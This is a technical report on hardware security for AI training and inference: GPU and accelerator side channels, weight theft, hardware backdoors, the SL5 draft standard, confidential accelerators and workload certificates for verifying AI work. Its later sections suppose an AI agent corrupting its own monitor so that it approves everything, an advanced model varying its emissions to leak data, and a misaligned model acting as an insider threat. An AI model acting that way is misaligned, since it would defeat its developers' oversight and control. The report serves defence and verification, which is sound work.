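A GPU's cores work in groups called compute units. Each unit has a small, fast "local memory" for data that its cores use repeatedly. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reported that some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so a program could read data the previous one had left there, even if the two programs belonged to different users.

The attacker needs only an ordinary account on the same machine. The attack program can be shorter than ten lines. It reserves local memory, reads it before writing anything there, and copies the contents somewhere permanent. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, so one run can collect

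84 × 65,536 bytes ≈ 5.5 megabytes.

Sorensen and Khlaaf used this to eavesdrop on another user's conversation with a language model. The model had 7 billion weights in 33 layers, and leaked about 181 megabytes per query. The attack had two steps:

1. The attacker compares leaked pieces of weights with public models to find out which one the victim is using. This works only if the victim's model is public.
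2. The attacker looks for the input to the model's last layer, which is only 4 kilobytes long and fits in local memory. Multiplying it by that layer's weights, which the attacker can download, gives the next word or part of a word.

Repeating the second step recovered most of the model's answer, with a few words missing, duplicated or replaced by similar ones. The attack exposed a private conversation rather than secret weights. The test favoured the attacker because the researchers had replaced part of the victim's software, llama.cpp, with their own code, which kept the last layer's input in local memory. They argue that well-optimised software would normally keep it there too.

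"LeftoverLocals" tested 11 devices and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google found it on some Imagination GPUs too. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were unaffected, and two Intel GPUs showed no leak. By February 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked. Qualcomm had fixed some devices through firmware and Imagination had updated its driver software, while AMD was still considering what to do. The AMD GPUs tested were consumer products, so the results are weaker evidence about AMD's data-centre accelerators.

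Clearing local memory after each program prevents the leak only if the GPU finishes clearing it before starting anything else. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs already cleared local memory, but as a separate job in the GPU's queue, so an attacker's program could run between the victim's program and the clearing job.

### Contention for caches and links

Clearing memory does not prevent leaks between programs that use the same hardware at the same time, because each can slow the other down and the delays can reveal what the other is doing. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022), in *Spy in the GPU-box*, used such delays to spy on one GPU from another. Their server was a DGX-1, an early relative of the DGX B300, with eight P100 GPUs joined by NVLink.

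Each P100 has a 4-megabyte cache divided into 2,048 sets, and each set holds 16 blocks of data. When a program on GPU B reads memory that belongs to GPU A, the data go into GPU A's cache. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker's program, running on GPU B, reads 16 blocks from its own memory on GPU A. It chooses blocks that fill one cache set.
2. The program waits while the victim's program runs on GPU A.
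3. It reads the same 16 blocks again and times each read. If the victim has used that set in the meantime, some of the attacker's blocks are no longer in the cache. Reading them takes about 950 clock cycles instead of 630.

The attacker repeats this for many sets to learn how the victim uses memory over time. The attacker never sees the victim's data and needs no special privileges.

Dutta and colleagues trained a classifier on such pictures, and it identified which of six programs was running in 99.91% of 7,200 tests. When they monitored a small neural network during training, the attacker's program counted an average of 5,653 blocks missing from the cache if the hidden layer had 64 neurons, and 10,197 if it had 512. The attacker could therefore infer the layer's size from a short list of possibilities, but could not learn the network's weights. No other programs were running during the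 tests, and a busy server would make the signal less clear.

Two programs can also use this contention to communicate secretly, which is called a covert channel. One program fills a cache set to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0, while the other times its reads. Dutta and colleagues sent 3.95 megabytes per second in this way, with 1.3% errors. At that speed, a malicious program that already had access to 16 gigabytes of weights could pass them to another program in

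16,000 / 3.95 ≈ 4,050 seconds,

or a little over an hour, even if the operator had blocked every ordinary connection between the two.

The link between GPUs can also leak information. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) measured NVLink on a DGX-1 and on a Google Cloud machine with eight V100 GPUs. Another program's transfer of only 4 bytes could delay the attacker's own transfer by more than 10%. NVIDIA's performance counters, which developers use to find out why a program is slow, revealed even more because some of them added up the traffic of all users on a link.

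The team tried to identify 18 applications, including ten neural networks in training. They measured success with the F1 score, which counts both missed and false identifications and is 100% for a perfect result. When the victim used two GPUs on the Google machine, the best score was 96.77% from timing alone and 97.78% with the counters. With eight GPUs, the scores fell to 73.41% and 85.40%. Even the lowest score is far better than guessing, which would be right about once in 18 attempts.

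Zhang and colleagues also spied from one virtual machine on another that used different GPUs. They identified which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was drawing with 3D software, with an F1 score of 88.57%. This attack required the counters, which an attacker can access by installing an older driver in their own virtual machine. The researchers created both virtual machines inside a single rented one, so the experiment doesn't show that Google would place two customers on linked GPUs.

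Neither team tested the switches that join GPUs in newer servers, so we cannot tell from their results how much a DGX B300 would leak. *PAGE404* (2026) studied a newer feature, in which hardware counts how often programs use each page of memory and helps move pages between the CPU and the GPU. The attacker and the victim were in separate partitions of one GPU, created with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, but this did not prevent leaks through the counting hardware, part of which the partitions still shared. The attacker could distinguish ten programs with 94% accuracy. When the victim ran a language model, the attacker could estimate the length of the text it processed to within 4.6 tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

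### Intel's built-in AI unit

Recent Intel server processors contain a matrix-calculation unit called AMX in each core. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that an AMX unit saves power by switching off in stages when idle. On a Xeon Gold 5420+, a multiplication took about 50 clock cycles if the unit was fully on and up to 20,000 if it had to power up first.

An attacker who can run a program on the same core can time an AMX multiplication. If it finishes quickly, another program used AMX recently. The timing difference also appears under Intel's SGX protection, so a dishonest operator could learn when a protected program uses AMX.

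This is useful because some models, such as mixture-of-experts models, do different amounts of work for different inputs. Kalyanapu and colleagues built a small one with two parts, or experts, and tried to tell which expert it had used. They were right every time when one expert had at least eight more layers than the other, 69% of the time when the difference was three layers, and 46% when it was two, which is no better than guessing. The attack would therefore probably fail on a model whose experts are all the same size.

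The team also tested whether a text had been part of a model's training data. Their model could stop halfway through its 24 layers if it was already confident, which happened more often with texts it had seen in training. The attack correctly identified 78% of the training texts and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 81%. It would be less useful if few of the texts came from the training data. If only one in a hundred did, the share of flagged texts that really came from it would be

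(0.78 × 0.01) / (0.78 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.99) ≈ 5%.

Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants. Keeping AMX on all the time would remove the timing difference but use up to 12% more power. The operating system could instead reset the unit whenever the core switches programs. With fewer than ten switches per second, this slows programs and raises power use by less than 2% each, but at a thousand switches per second, programs run about 30% slower.

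### Electromagnetic emissions

The currents in a chip produce weak electromagnetic fields, which change with the calculation. An attacker close enough to measure these fields does not need to run a program on the machine at the same time as the victim.

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used these emissions to recover the architecture of models on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices such as cameras. They removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral development board and scanned the chip with a probe to find the spot with the strongest signal. They also assumed the attacker can run other models on the board.

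The attack recovers one layer at a time. The attacker runs layers with different settings on the board, finds the one whose emissions best match those of the victim's first layer, and moves on to the next layer. If each of three layers had 1,000 possible settings, testing each layer separately would take 3,000 comparisons, while testing every combination would take 1,000³, or a billion.

The team recovered the layer settings with 99.91% accuracy on models that included three well-known image-recognition networks. They did not recover the weights. Their university, NC State, says they reported the problem to Google.

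Emissions can reveal weights too. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) shows this for image-recognition models on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers with a built-in GPU. The GPU calculates each result as a series of partial sums, and the emissions from each partial sum reveal one or a few weights.

A simplified example shows how the attacker can work out a weight. Suppose the emissions are stronger when a result contains more binary ones, and the attacker knows the inputs but not whether the weight is 3 or 5:

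| Input | Binary result if the weight is 3 | Ones | Binary result if the weight is 5 | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 101 | 2 |
| 2 | 110 | 2 | 1010 | 2 |
| 3 | 1001 | 2 | 1111 | 4 |
| 5 | 1111 | 4 | 11001 | 3 |

If the signal is strongest for the input 3, the weight is probably 5. Real measurements are very noisy, so the attacker has to repeat them many times and use statistics to estimate the weight.

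These boards are much easier targets than a data-centre accelerator. The Edge TPU uses about 2 watts and normally runs one small model, while a server has several large GPUs running at the same time and processing many requests together. An attacker targeting a large model would also have far more weights to recover. Even at a thousand per second, a model with 100 billion weights would take more than three years.

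Researchers have begun to study harder targets. *Kraken* (2026) extends weight extraction to Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix calculations in modern NVIDIA GPUs, and describes an attack on language models that uses an antenna farther from the chip. But none of these studies shows anyone using emissions to steal a large model's weights from a working data centre.

*Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues) argues that access to small devices allows some attacks that are not feasible in a data centre. That is true for a remote customer, but the data centre's operator can open the servers and may also be able to run test programs on them.

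### What exclusive use can prevent

A cloud customer can avoid many of these leaks by not sharing hardware, but the protection depends on how much of the system they have to themselves.

| Source of the leak | Does it help to have a whole GPU? | Does it help to have a whole cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleared local memory | Yes, if the GPU clears it before the next customer arrives | Yes, on the same condition |
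| A GPU's cache, observed over NVLink | No, if another customer's GPU can reach its memory | Yes |
| NVLink traffic | No, if another customer uses a connected GPU | Yes |
| The power state of Intel's AMX unit | No, because the unit is in the CPU | Yes, against other customers' programs on the same core |
| Electromagnetic emissions | No | No |

Renting a complete server removes most of the risks that renting a cluster removes, as long as the server's GPUs have no NVLink connection to other customers' GPUs. In a rack-sized system such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, the customer would need the whole rack or a reliable way to divide it.

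Giving one customer exclusive use of an accelerator does not stop a covert channel between two of that customer's own programs, one of which might contain malicious code. People who send requests to a model can also still measure how long it takes to answer.

If customers have to share hardware, restricting the counters helps only partly. NVIDIA has offered a driver setting for this since 2019. Zhang and colleagues could still identify the cartoon characters from timing alone with an F1 score above 83%, at least within one virtual machine. When they read the counters only once per second, the score was above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing.

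Programmers can also write constant-time code, but this slows down models that save time by skipping work. A mixture-of-experts model that normally uses 2 of its 16 experts would have to run all 16 and discard most of the results, which could make it up to eight times slower. Constant-time code also does not hide the model's architecture, since a large layer still takes longer than a small one.

Nor does it stop emissions, because the same instruction produces different signals for different numbers. Operators can add shielding and keep strangers away from the servers, but a customer who distrusts the operator cannot rely on either. A defence called masking changes the calculation itself. Instead of multiplying a secret weight w by an input x, the chip chooses a new random number r each time and calculates

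w·x = (w − r)·x + r·x.

With masking, the chip never handles w directly, so an attacker who measures only one of the two multiplications learns nothing about w. An attacker who measures both can still combine the measurements to learn about w, but needs many more of them. Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications, so the owner of a training cluster would need roughly twice as many accelerators to do the same work in the same time.

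## Protecting the computers that train AI

Few developers would buy twice as many accelerators just to hide electromagnetic emissions. Whether a protection is worth its cost depends on who can reach the machines and what they could steal or damage.

| Attacker | Shared rented GPU | Whole rented cluster | Developer's own site |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who runs code | Other customers | The developer's own staff, programs and AI agents | The developer's own staff, programs and AI agents |
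| Operator | The provider, or a hacker who has taken over its software | The provider, or a hacker who has taken over its software | A dishonest administrator or a hacker |
| Owner with physical access | The provider | The provider, perhaps under government orders | Technicians and guards, and suppliers before delivery |

On a shared GPU, the most realistic attacker is another customer. The victim is probably adapting a small model, since large training runs need whole GPUs. The attacker could copy the model's weights, as in GPUBreach, or damage them. Lost running time matters less because the victim can restart on another machine.

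A developer that rents a whole cluster doesn't share its GPUs with other customers, but the weights at stake may have cost far more to train. The provider still controls the host software and the baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Confidential computing can protect the weights and the training from a dishonest administrator, but only as far as the CPU's own protection holds. The developer has to rely on the contract for uptime.

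A developer with its own site can choose its guards and separate the people who handle the hardware from those who control the software. But an administrator with access to everything could copy the weights or sabotage months of training. The developer also must rely on hardware that other companies designed, built and delivered.

### Why wrong results can cost more than a crash

Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else they need to resume training. Suppose a run on 16,000 GPUs saves one every 30 minutes. A crash then loses 15 minutes of work on average, or

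16,000 × 0.25 = 4,000 GPU-hours,

plus the time to restart. If one GPU instead starts to send slightly wrong gradients, the other GPUs add them to their own, and the error reaches every copy of the weights in the same step. If nobody notices for ten days, the developer may have to repeat

16,000 × 240 = 3.84 million GPU-hours.

Every checkpoint from those ten days contains the damage. With 480 checkpoints, a developer could find the last good one in about nine tests by halving the range each time, but only if the test reliably distinguishes a damaged model from a sound one.

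Training can often absorb random errors because they partly cancel out. If each of n steps adds a random error of typical size e, the total error is usually around e × √n. If an attacker makes every error push in the same direction, the total is e × n, which is 100 times larger after 10,000 steps. This calculation ignores any correction by later training steps, but it shows why developers cannot estimate the harm from sabotage by looking at the harm from ordinary hardware faults. When a machine detects a fault it cannot repair, stopping is often better than continuing with wrong data.

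### What the SL5 draft requires of accelerators

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed public attempt to turn such threats into requirements. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach "Security Level 5", a RAND report's term for protection against the most capable states, by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes that attackers could mount an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

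Version 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It keeps the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines on a network with no outside connection. The accelerators there have to meet five main requirements:

| Requirement | What the accelerator must do | What this blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in root of trust | Keep its identity key in storage that the host cannot read | An imitation accelerator, or a hacked host that tries to steal the key |
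| Device-controlled memory isolation | Decide for itself which of its memory the host can reach | An administrator who tries to copy the weights by DMA |
| Encrypted links | Encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators | A probe on NVLink or a similar connection |
| Tamper protection | Protect its cores and memory wherever they hold unencrypted data | Someone who opens the package to read the weights |
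| Signed code only | Reject firmware and programs without an approved signature | Altered firmware, or an attacker's own GPU program |

Requiring signed code would stop the GPUBreach attack at the start, because the attacker has to run their own program on the GPU. Device-controlled isolation addresses the separate danger of a hostile host. The draft also requires the accelerator to withdraw the host's access to a piece of memory before decrypting the data there, and to finish encrypting the results before restoring access. Otherwise the host could briefly read the unencrypted data.

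None of the five hides the chip's emissions, so the draft requires shielded racks for machines that process the protected models. The shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which reduces their power by a factor of

10^(100/10) = 10 billion.

Thiergart and colleagues also want the racks because an advanced model could potentially vary its own emissions to send out information.

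A limit on outgoing data is meant to hold even if every other protection fails. At one megabit per second, for example, an attacker would need

(16 × 10¹² bits) / (10⁶ bits per second) = 16 million seconds,

or about 185 days, to send out a 2-terabyte model. The draft leaves the actual limit open. A low limit also blocks the developer's own large transfers, so each enclave must be in one building, and larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

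### Where commercial accelerators fall short

Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial accelerators still lack some of what the draft requires. NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on a TEE in the CPU to isolate memory and check code, whereas the draft requires the accelerator to control both. An attacker who defeats the CPU's protection, as in TEE.fail or Fabricked, could therefore bypass the GPU's protection too. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks.

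NVIDIA now advertises "Confidential Bare Metal" for protecting models in cloud and company data centres. Judging by its name, customers may not need a virtual machine, but they might still depend on the CPU. Buyers would therefore need to know which component controls whether the host can read GPU memory.

According to the draft, buyers should demand these features while the chip is being designed, because they can't be added after it is made. The draft's open questions include whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

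Products also lack a defence against what the draft calls composition attacks, in which a host combines permitted operations to leak data. Suppose an accelerator runs only signed programs, and one of them multiplies matrices. The host cannot read the weights W, but it can choose the input. If it supplies the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the result is

W × I = W.

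The accelerator would then send out the weights as if they were an ordinary answer. Every program would have a valid signature and do what its designers intended. Encrypting the result would not help if the host's operator were working with someone who had the key.

One remedy is to make the accelerator's firmware accept only an approved sequence of operations. Another is to merge many operations into a single program, called a fused kernel, and verify that no fused kernel, alone or combined with others, can leak data. Developers could use fused kernels without waiting for chip makers, but their software would become harder to write. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either remedy suits all the work developers do with weights. Research into how a model works seems especially difficult, because researchers need to read the intermediate values that these restrictions are supposed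 to keep inside the accelerator.

### Ascend-CC

One design the draft considers promising is Ascend-CC, which doesn't require customers to trust the CPU. A team from Huawei and ETH Zurich built it for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) presents the design, and *GUARDAIN* describes a reworked version.

The design assumes that three parties distrust each other: the company that owns the model, the person who supplies the data and the cloud company that runs the machine. The accelerator proves its identity and firmware with a built-in key, then agrees on separate encryption keys with the model's owner and the data's owner. After that, it works as follows:

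1. The host copies the encrypted model and data into the accelerator's memory and asks it to start.
2. The accelerator removes this memory from the host's reach. If it cannot, it stops.
3. It compares the list of operations with a signed list, so the host cannot add a step that copies out the weights.
4. Processor cores inside the accelerator decrypt the model and data.
5. The accelerator runs the model and encrypts the answer with the data owner's key.
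6. Only then does the host regain access to the memory that holds the answer.
7. The accelerator erases the input before accepting the next one. It keeps the model locked until the session ends.

TEE.fail's forged CPU reports would be useless against this design, because the customer never relies on a CPU report. The design's security depends entirely on the accelerator's own key and Huawei's firmware.

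Dhar and colleagues built GUARDAIN on an Ascend 910A by changing its firmware and software, without new hardware. With GUARDAIN, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 0.028% longer to run on an input of about 2,000 tokens. A much smaller model, GPT-Neo, took 0.91% longer with the same input length and 16% longer with 50 tokens, because encryption adds a fixed delay that makes up a larger share of a shorter calculation.

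Most of the extra work happens when a model loads. For GPT-Neo, it added 0.17 seconds, making loading 50% to 71% slower. Locking the memory of a 7-billion-weight model took about 7 seconds with 4-kilobyte pages. With 1-gigabyte pages, each page took about 15 microseconds, so locking 14 gigabytes would take about 0.2 milliseconds.

The training tests are less useful for judging a large cluster. Protection slowed the training of a language model with 162 million weights by 0.16%, but on one accelerator. Large models need many accelerators, which would have to encrypt their gradients before exchanging them. The link between Ascend 910A chips carries 480 gigabits per second, or 60 gigabytes. The cores that do the encryption manage at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, so they would be about

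60 / 6.1 ≈ 10

times too slow to fill it. Dhar and colleagues agree that this would take dedicated encryption circuits. Their design also allows only one customer per accelerator and excludes side channels.

*SecNPU* (2025) proposes another protected accelerator that does not depend on the CPU's TEE. Its evidence comes from a circuit design and a simulator. The two projects suggest that a single chip can be protected without relying on the CPU, but neither shows how a large training cluster would perform.

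### Memory that detects changes

GPUThor showed that ECC can "correct" data to the wrong value. Corrupted data is much less likely to pass a cryptographic check, like the one that protects each PCIe packet. The accelerator stores a check value with each block of memory and checks it when reading the block. With an 8-byte value, a random change has a chance of about one in 2⁶⁴, or 1 in 18 billion billion, of going unnoticed. The check cannot repair the data, but it lets the machine report corruption that would otherwise be silent.

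An 8-byte check value for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% (8/64) to memory traffic. Attackers can still restore an old block together with its old check value. To prevent this, the accelerator uses a version number that increases with every write, but it must then protect the version numbers too.

The usual solution is a tree of check values. Each value covers several others below it, and the one at the top stays inside the chip, where an attacker cannot replace it. If each value covers eight below it, protecting 64 gigabytes in blocks of 64 bytes requires

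log₈(2³⁰) = 10 levels,

and a single read may have to go through all of them.

AI accelerators can avoid much of this because a neural network uses its memory in a predictable order. For instance, if every weight changes once per training step, the step number could serve as the version number, and the accelerator would not need to store a separate one for each block.

*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same regularity to reduce memory traffic. It combines the check values of all the blocks in a layer by XOR, the operation ⊕ from PCIe encryption, so that the accelerator can keep the result on the chip. With plain XOR, an attacker could swap two blocks without changing the result, since a ⊕ b = b ⊕ a. *SeDA* therefore includes each block's position in its check value.

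SeDA also tries to use fewer encryption circuits. AES produces 16 bytes of the random-looking string k at a time, but the accelerator may need 64. Using the same 16 bytes four times would be dangerous because model data often contain many zeros and 0 ⊕ k = k, so the most common encrypted value would probably be k itself. SeDA instead combines k with a different number r for each 16-byte segment, taking each r from numbers that AES already calculates from its key.

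This shortcut needs independent review, because the numbers r stay the same from block to block. For two segments, the strings differ by

(k ⊕ r₁) ⊕ (k ⊕ r₂) = r₁ ⊕ r₂,

which no longer contains k. An attacker who knew the contents of one block could calculate this difference and use it to compare segments in every other block. Xuan and colleagues also describe a variant that mixes the block's address and version number into the key calculation, which should avoid the problem. They present it as a way to produce more strings, not as a correction.

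In simulation, SeDA reduced the slowdown from protection by about 12%. A follow-up, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026), reports a similar gain in speed and 87.6% better energy efficiency than earlier protected designs. SeDA simulated a server chip modelled on Google's first TPU, with 20 gigabytes of memory traffic per second, very little by current standards. Both designs assume that nobody can observe or alter the inside of the accelerator.

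This protection is harder to coordinate when a CPU and an accelerator work together. According to *TensorTEE* (2024), CPUs keep version numbers for very small blocks of memory while accelerators use larger blocks, and the mismatch slows down work they share. Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that even two block sizes are too few for computers that combine several kinds of processor.

### Hardware altered before delivery

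Even perfect memory protection cannot help if the chip itself is malicious. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, split a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. A backdoor makes the system give a wrong answer whenever the input contains a secret trigger, such as a small red square in a picture. Their attack has three parts:

1. The attacker changes the model slightly so that up to three neurons respond unusually strongly to the trigger.
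2. A hidden circuit in the chip watches one or a few bits of those neurons' outputs.
3. When it recognises the signal, another circuit changes the model's final scores so that the wrong answer wins.

The attack succeeded every time on three common image datasets and almost every time on ImageNet, a larger one. It barely affected accuracy on normal images. The added circuits could take up as little as 0.01% of the chip's area.

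Separate tests of the model and the chip can both miss the attack. Without the hidden circuit, the model answers correctly even when the trigger is present, so a scan of the model finds no complete backdoor. To make the chip misbehave, a tester would have to search an enormous number of possible inputs for one that produces the right signal. The hidden circuit could also stay inactive for months.

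Amgain and colleagues studied custom chips for small devices and excluded commercial GPUs. They assumed an attacker who knows the model and can change it to match the chip. A training cluster would be a harder target because the weights keep changing and the chip maker may not know which models a customer will run. The result is a reason to test models on the hardware that will run them, but it is weak evidence that anyone could use this attack against a large training run.

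*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes a simulated attack in which a dishonest factory swaps some of the input wires of the circuits that add numbers. The sum stays the same, but selected transistors remain under electrical stress for longer and wear out faster. They slow down until some results arrive too late and the chip uses wrong values. The attack adds no circuits and does not depend on a particular AI model.

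After four simulated years, accuracy had fallen by an average of 51% for image-recognition networks and 14% for transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. The largest loss was 64%. The altered chips would pass a test on delivery because they would still calculate correctly at that point. Based on Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how long older chips stay in use, some accelerators may no longer be used for advanced training by the time the damage appears. Owners who keep them longer could check for damage by repeating calculations with known answers throughout the chips' lives.

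The SL5 draft calls for several supply-chain controls. Buyers assess suppliers continuously and pass their requirements on to subcontractors. Suppliers screen the people who work on critical hardware and protect chips from tampering during design and manufacture. Before accepting accelerators, buyers test a sample to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They also use X-ray, material and electrical inspection to check critical parts before use and periodically afterwards.

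How much a sample reveals depends on how many chips the attacker altered. If 1% of a large delivery is altered and the inspection always recognises an altered chip, a sample of 300 finds at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only one of 16,000 chips is altered, the same sample of 300 has a less than 2% chance of including it. A factory that changes the design itself alters every chip, so even a small sample would include the change. But the inspector would still have to recognise it, and a few swapped wires are much harder to spot than a missing security feature.

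### Mixed fleets

A developer could buy accelerators from several suppliers so that one flaw does not affect them all. The SL5 draft recommends diverse suppliers where feasible, but requires two different products only for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. The second device encrypts the output of the first, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both.

Accelerators in a mixed fleet usually work side by side. If both kinds hold a full copy of the weights, a thief has to defeat only one of them. Suppose each product has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the thief can exploit, and the two chances are independent:

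| Arrangement | What the thief needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One product | A flaw in that product | 10% |
| Two products in sequence | Flaws in both | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| Two products side by side | A flaw in either | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |

A mixed fleet can therefore make theft easier, even though it makes a complete shutdown less likely. If a driver flaw stops one supplier's accelerators, the others can keep working. Developers can also look for silent errors by running the same calculation on accelerators from two suppliers. They must allow for small differences in the results, because the two designs may round numbers differently or add them in a different order.

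A second supplier's accelerators also give the security team more to test. If they share servers with the first supplier's, they can create new pairings with every other kind of component. Separate clusters avoid direct links between the two suppliers' accelerators, but the team still needs two sets of drivers, firmware updates and attestation checks. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that diversity can add complexity and lead to configuration mistakes.

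It usually makes more sense to keep each supplier's accelerators in separate clusters and store the most valuable weights on only one supplier's hardware. The developer then has other accelerators to fall back on if that supplier's products fail, without giving thieves a second way to reach the same weights.

### AI agents as accelerator users

An AI agent that writes and runs its own GPU code has the same access as an ordinary user, which is all that GPUBreach requires. The driver handles this code the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it. An agent that can start containers from its own images could also exploit flaws like those in NVIDIA's toolkit.

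The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, is mainly intended for a developer close to automating AI research. It would have AI systems run their experiments in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected model weights. An agent that took over one of those machines would still have to cross an enclave's boundary to reach the weights. Code that needs the weights has to pass tests and be signed before it enters an enclave.

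Signatures offer less protection if agents write more code than people can check. If each reviewer checks 500 lines an hour, reviewing 100,000 lines a day would take 25 people working eight-hour days. If reviewers approve code without reading it, the signature proves only that the code went through the procedure. Automated tests can reduce the work, but testing each program separately may not reveal how several could combine to leak data.

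AI systems may also help people find flaws in the hardware and its software. With help from AI, Hasan and colleagues found a missing check in a published accelerator design. They found it only in simulation, so their result does not show that an AI agent could break out of a working cluster. But Lin and colleagues found the weaknesses behind GPUBreach partly by reading the driver's source code, and someone could ask an AI system to check the same code for similar mistakes.

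Developers can already treat agents as untrusted users by running the agents' code on separate machines with ECC and the IOMMU turned on, and by investigating any sudden rise in corrected memory errors. They should also install driver updates on those machines first, since an experiment is easier to interrupt than a long training run. The SL5 draft treats a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider threat. Many of its defences against states would also restrict such a model, but version 0.1 contains no measures designed specifically for that case.

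## Using hardware to monitor and verify AI work

A developer who treats an AI agent as a possible insider threat will also want to monitor it, using a program or a second AI model that reads what the agent does and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. The developer runs this monitor for its own benefit, so it wants accurate results. Hardware could also give outsiders, such as a regulator or another state, evidence of what a cluster has computed, but then whoever runs the machines may want to deceive the people checking them.

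### Monitors that share hardware with the work they watch

A monitor on the same machine as the agent is only as reliable as that machine. If the monitor is a language model, its weights are in GPU memory, and its calculations pass through the same driver and libraries as the agent's. The host's operating system controls the log of the monitor's verdicts.

In GPUBreach, altered library code made models give useless answers that still looked valid. An AI agent that did this to its monitor might make it approve everything. This is an inference, because Lin and colleagues attacked image-recognition models, not a monitor. The agent would also have to run its own code on a vulnerable GPU shared with the monitor, which a developer can avoid.

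The developer can test for such damage by planting examples of bad behaviour among the agent's real actions. Suppose a sound monitor catches 90% of them. The chance that it misses five in a row is

0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000,

so five misses almost certainly mean that something is broken. This works only if the attacker cannot tell the planted examples from real actions. A subtler attack might make the monitor overlook one kind of action, and the test would miss it unless the examples included that kind.

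The log itself needs protection from tampering. Each new entry can include a hash of the entry before it, and the machine can send the latest hash to another computer every minute. Somebody who takes over the host later can still write false new entries, but cannot change old ones unnoticed, because the hashes would no longer match.

A stronger measure is to run the monitor on another machine. Petrie and Aarne consider both shared and separate hardware for a language model that checks records of an accelerator's work. With separate hardware, an attacker who controls the agent's GPU cannot reach the monitor's weights or code directly. But the monitor can check only the records it receives, and a compromised host could send false ones. The developer would therefore have to collect some records at a point the host does not control, such as a network card with its own processor.

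### What a workload certificate contains

Verifying AI work is even harder for outsiders, because they depend on the machine's owner for almost everything they know. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

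A hardware-backed workload certificate could provide one. It is a signed statement of how a cluster produced a result, such as a trained model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe how certificates might work for clusters that use thousands of chips for several months. In outline:

1. The owner declares whether a job is training or inference (running a finished model), and which parts of memory will hold the weights and data.
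2. Secure boot ensures that the chips run system software that the verifier has approved.
3. While the job runs, this software records the code and data that the chips use.
4. The software compares the record with the declaration. In training, for example, the accelerators repeatedly combine their results, so the data declared as weights should move between chips in a matching pattern.
5. The hardware signs the outcome with its private key.
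6. The verifier checks the signature and compares the outcome with the rules.

Ordinary attestation covers only which software a machine started. The third and fourth steps go much further and are the hardest to get right. An owner could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as harmless output, so the software has to track the data inside the cluster. In return, the certificate can leave out the weights and state only, for example, that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train or that it passed a safety test.

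An owner could also run a forbidden job and never show anyone its certificate. Chips could therefore keep a count of their certificates in storage that only allows the number to rise. The verifier could also add up the time that the certificates account for. A cluster of 10,000 chips has

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

in a month. If the certificates cover 6.9 million, 300,000 remain unexplained. That would be too little for a forbidden run that needs 2 million, but the owner could spread the run over seven months, so the verifier has to add up the gaps from month to month. A certificate from one chip also does not show that all the chips connected to it are reporting.

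### Why this is harder than cloud security

Confidential computing usually excludes physical attacks from its threat model and relies on the cloud company to secure its data centres. In verification, the data centre's owner is the party under suspicion. It can open machines in private and spend months practising on spare ones. Any company or state could afford an interposer like the one in TEE.fail.

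A cloud customer needs evidence only about their own job, but a verifier has to learn about jobs that nobody declared. The verifier therefore needs to know that the approved software was running all the time, not only when someone asked for evidence.

Finally, the owner and the verifier distrust each other. The owner fears that the verifier will steal the model, so the evidence must reveal very little about it. The verifier may distrust the company that designed the chip, a concern cloud customers rarely have. If American and Chinese inspectors had to rely on each other's chips, a valid signature from the manufacturer would not convince either side.

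### Three designs

The proposals differ mainly in where they put the hardware that does the checking.

| Design | What the verifier has to trust | New interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates from existing accelerators | The keys, firmware and manufacturers of the accelerators and CPUs | The signed records and the service that checks them |
| flexHEG | An added processor, its enclosure and whoever approves its updates | Connections to the network and the accelerator's memory; encrypted channels between the added processors; updates and licences |
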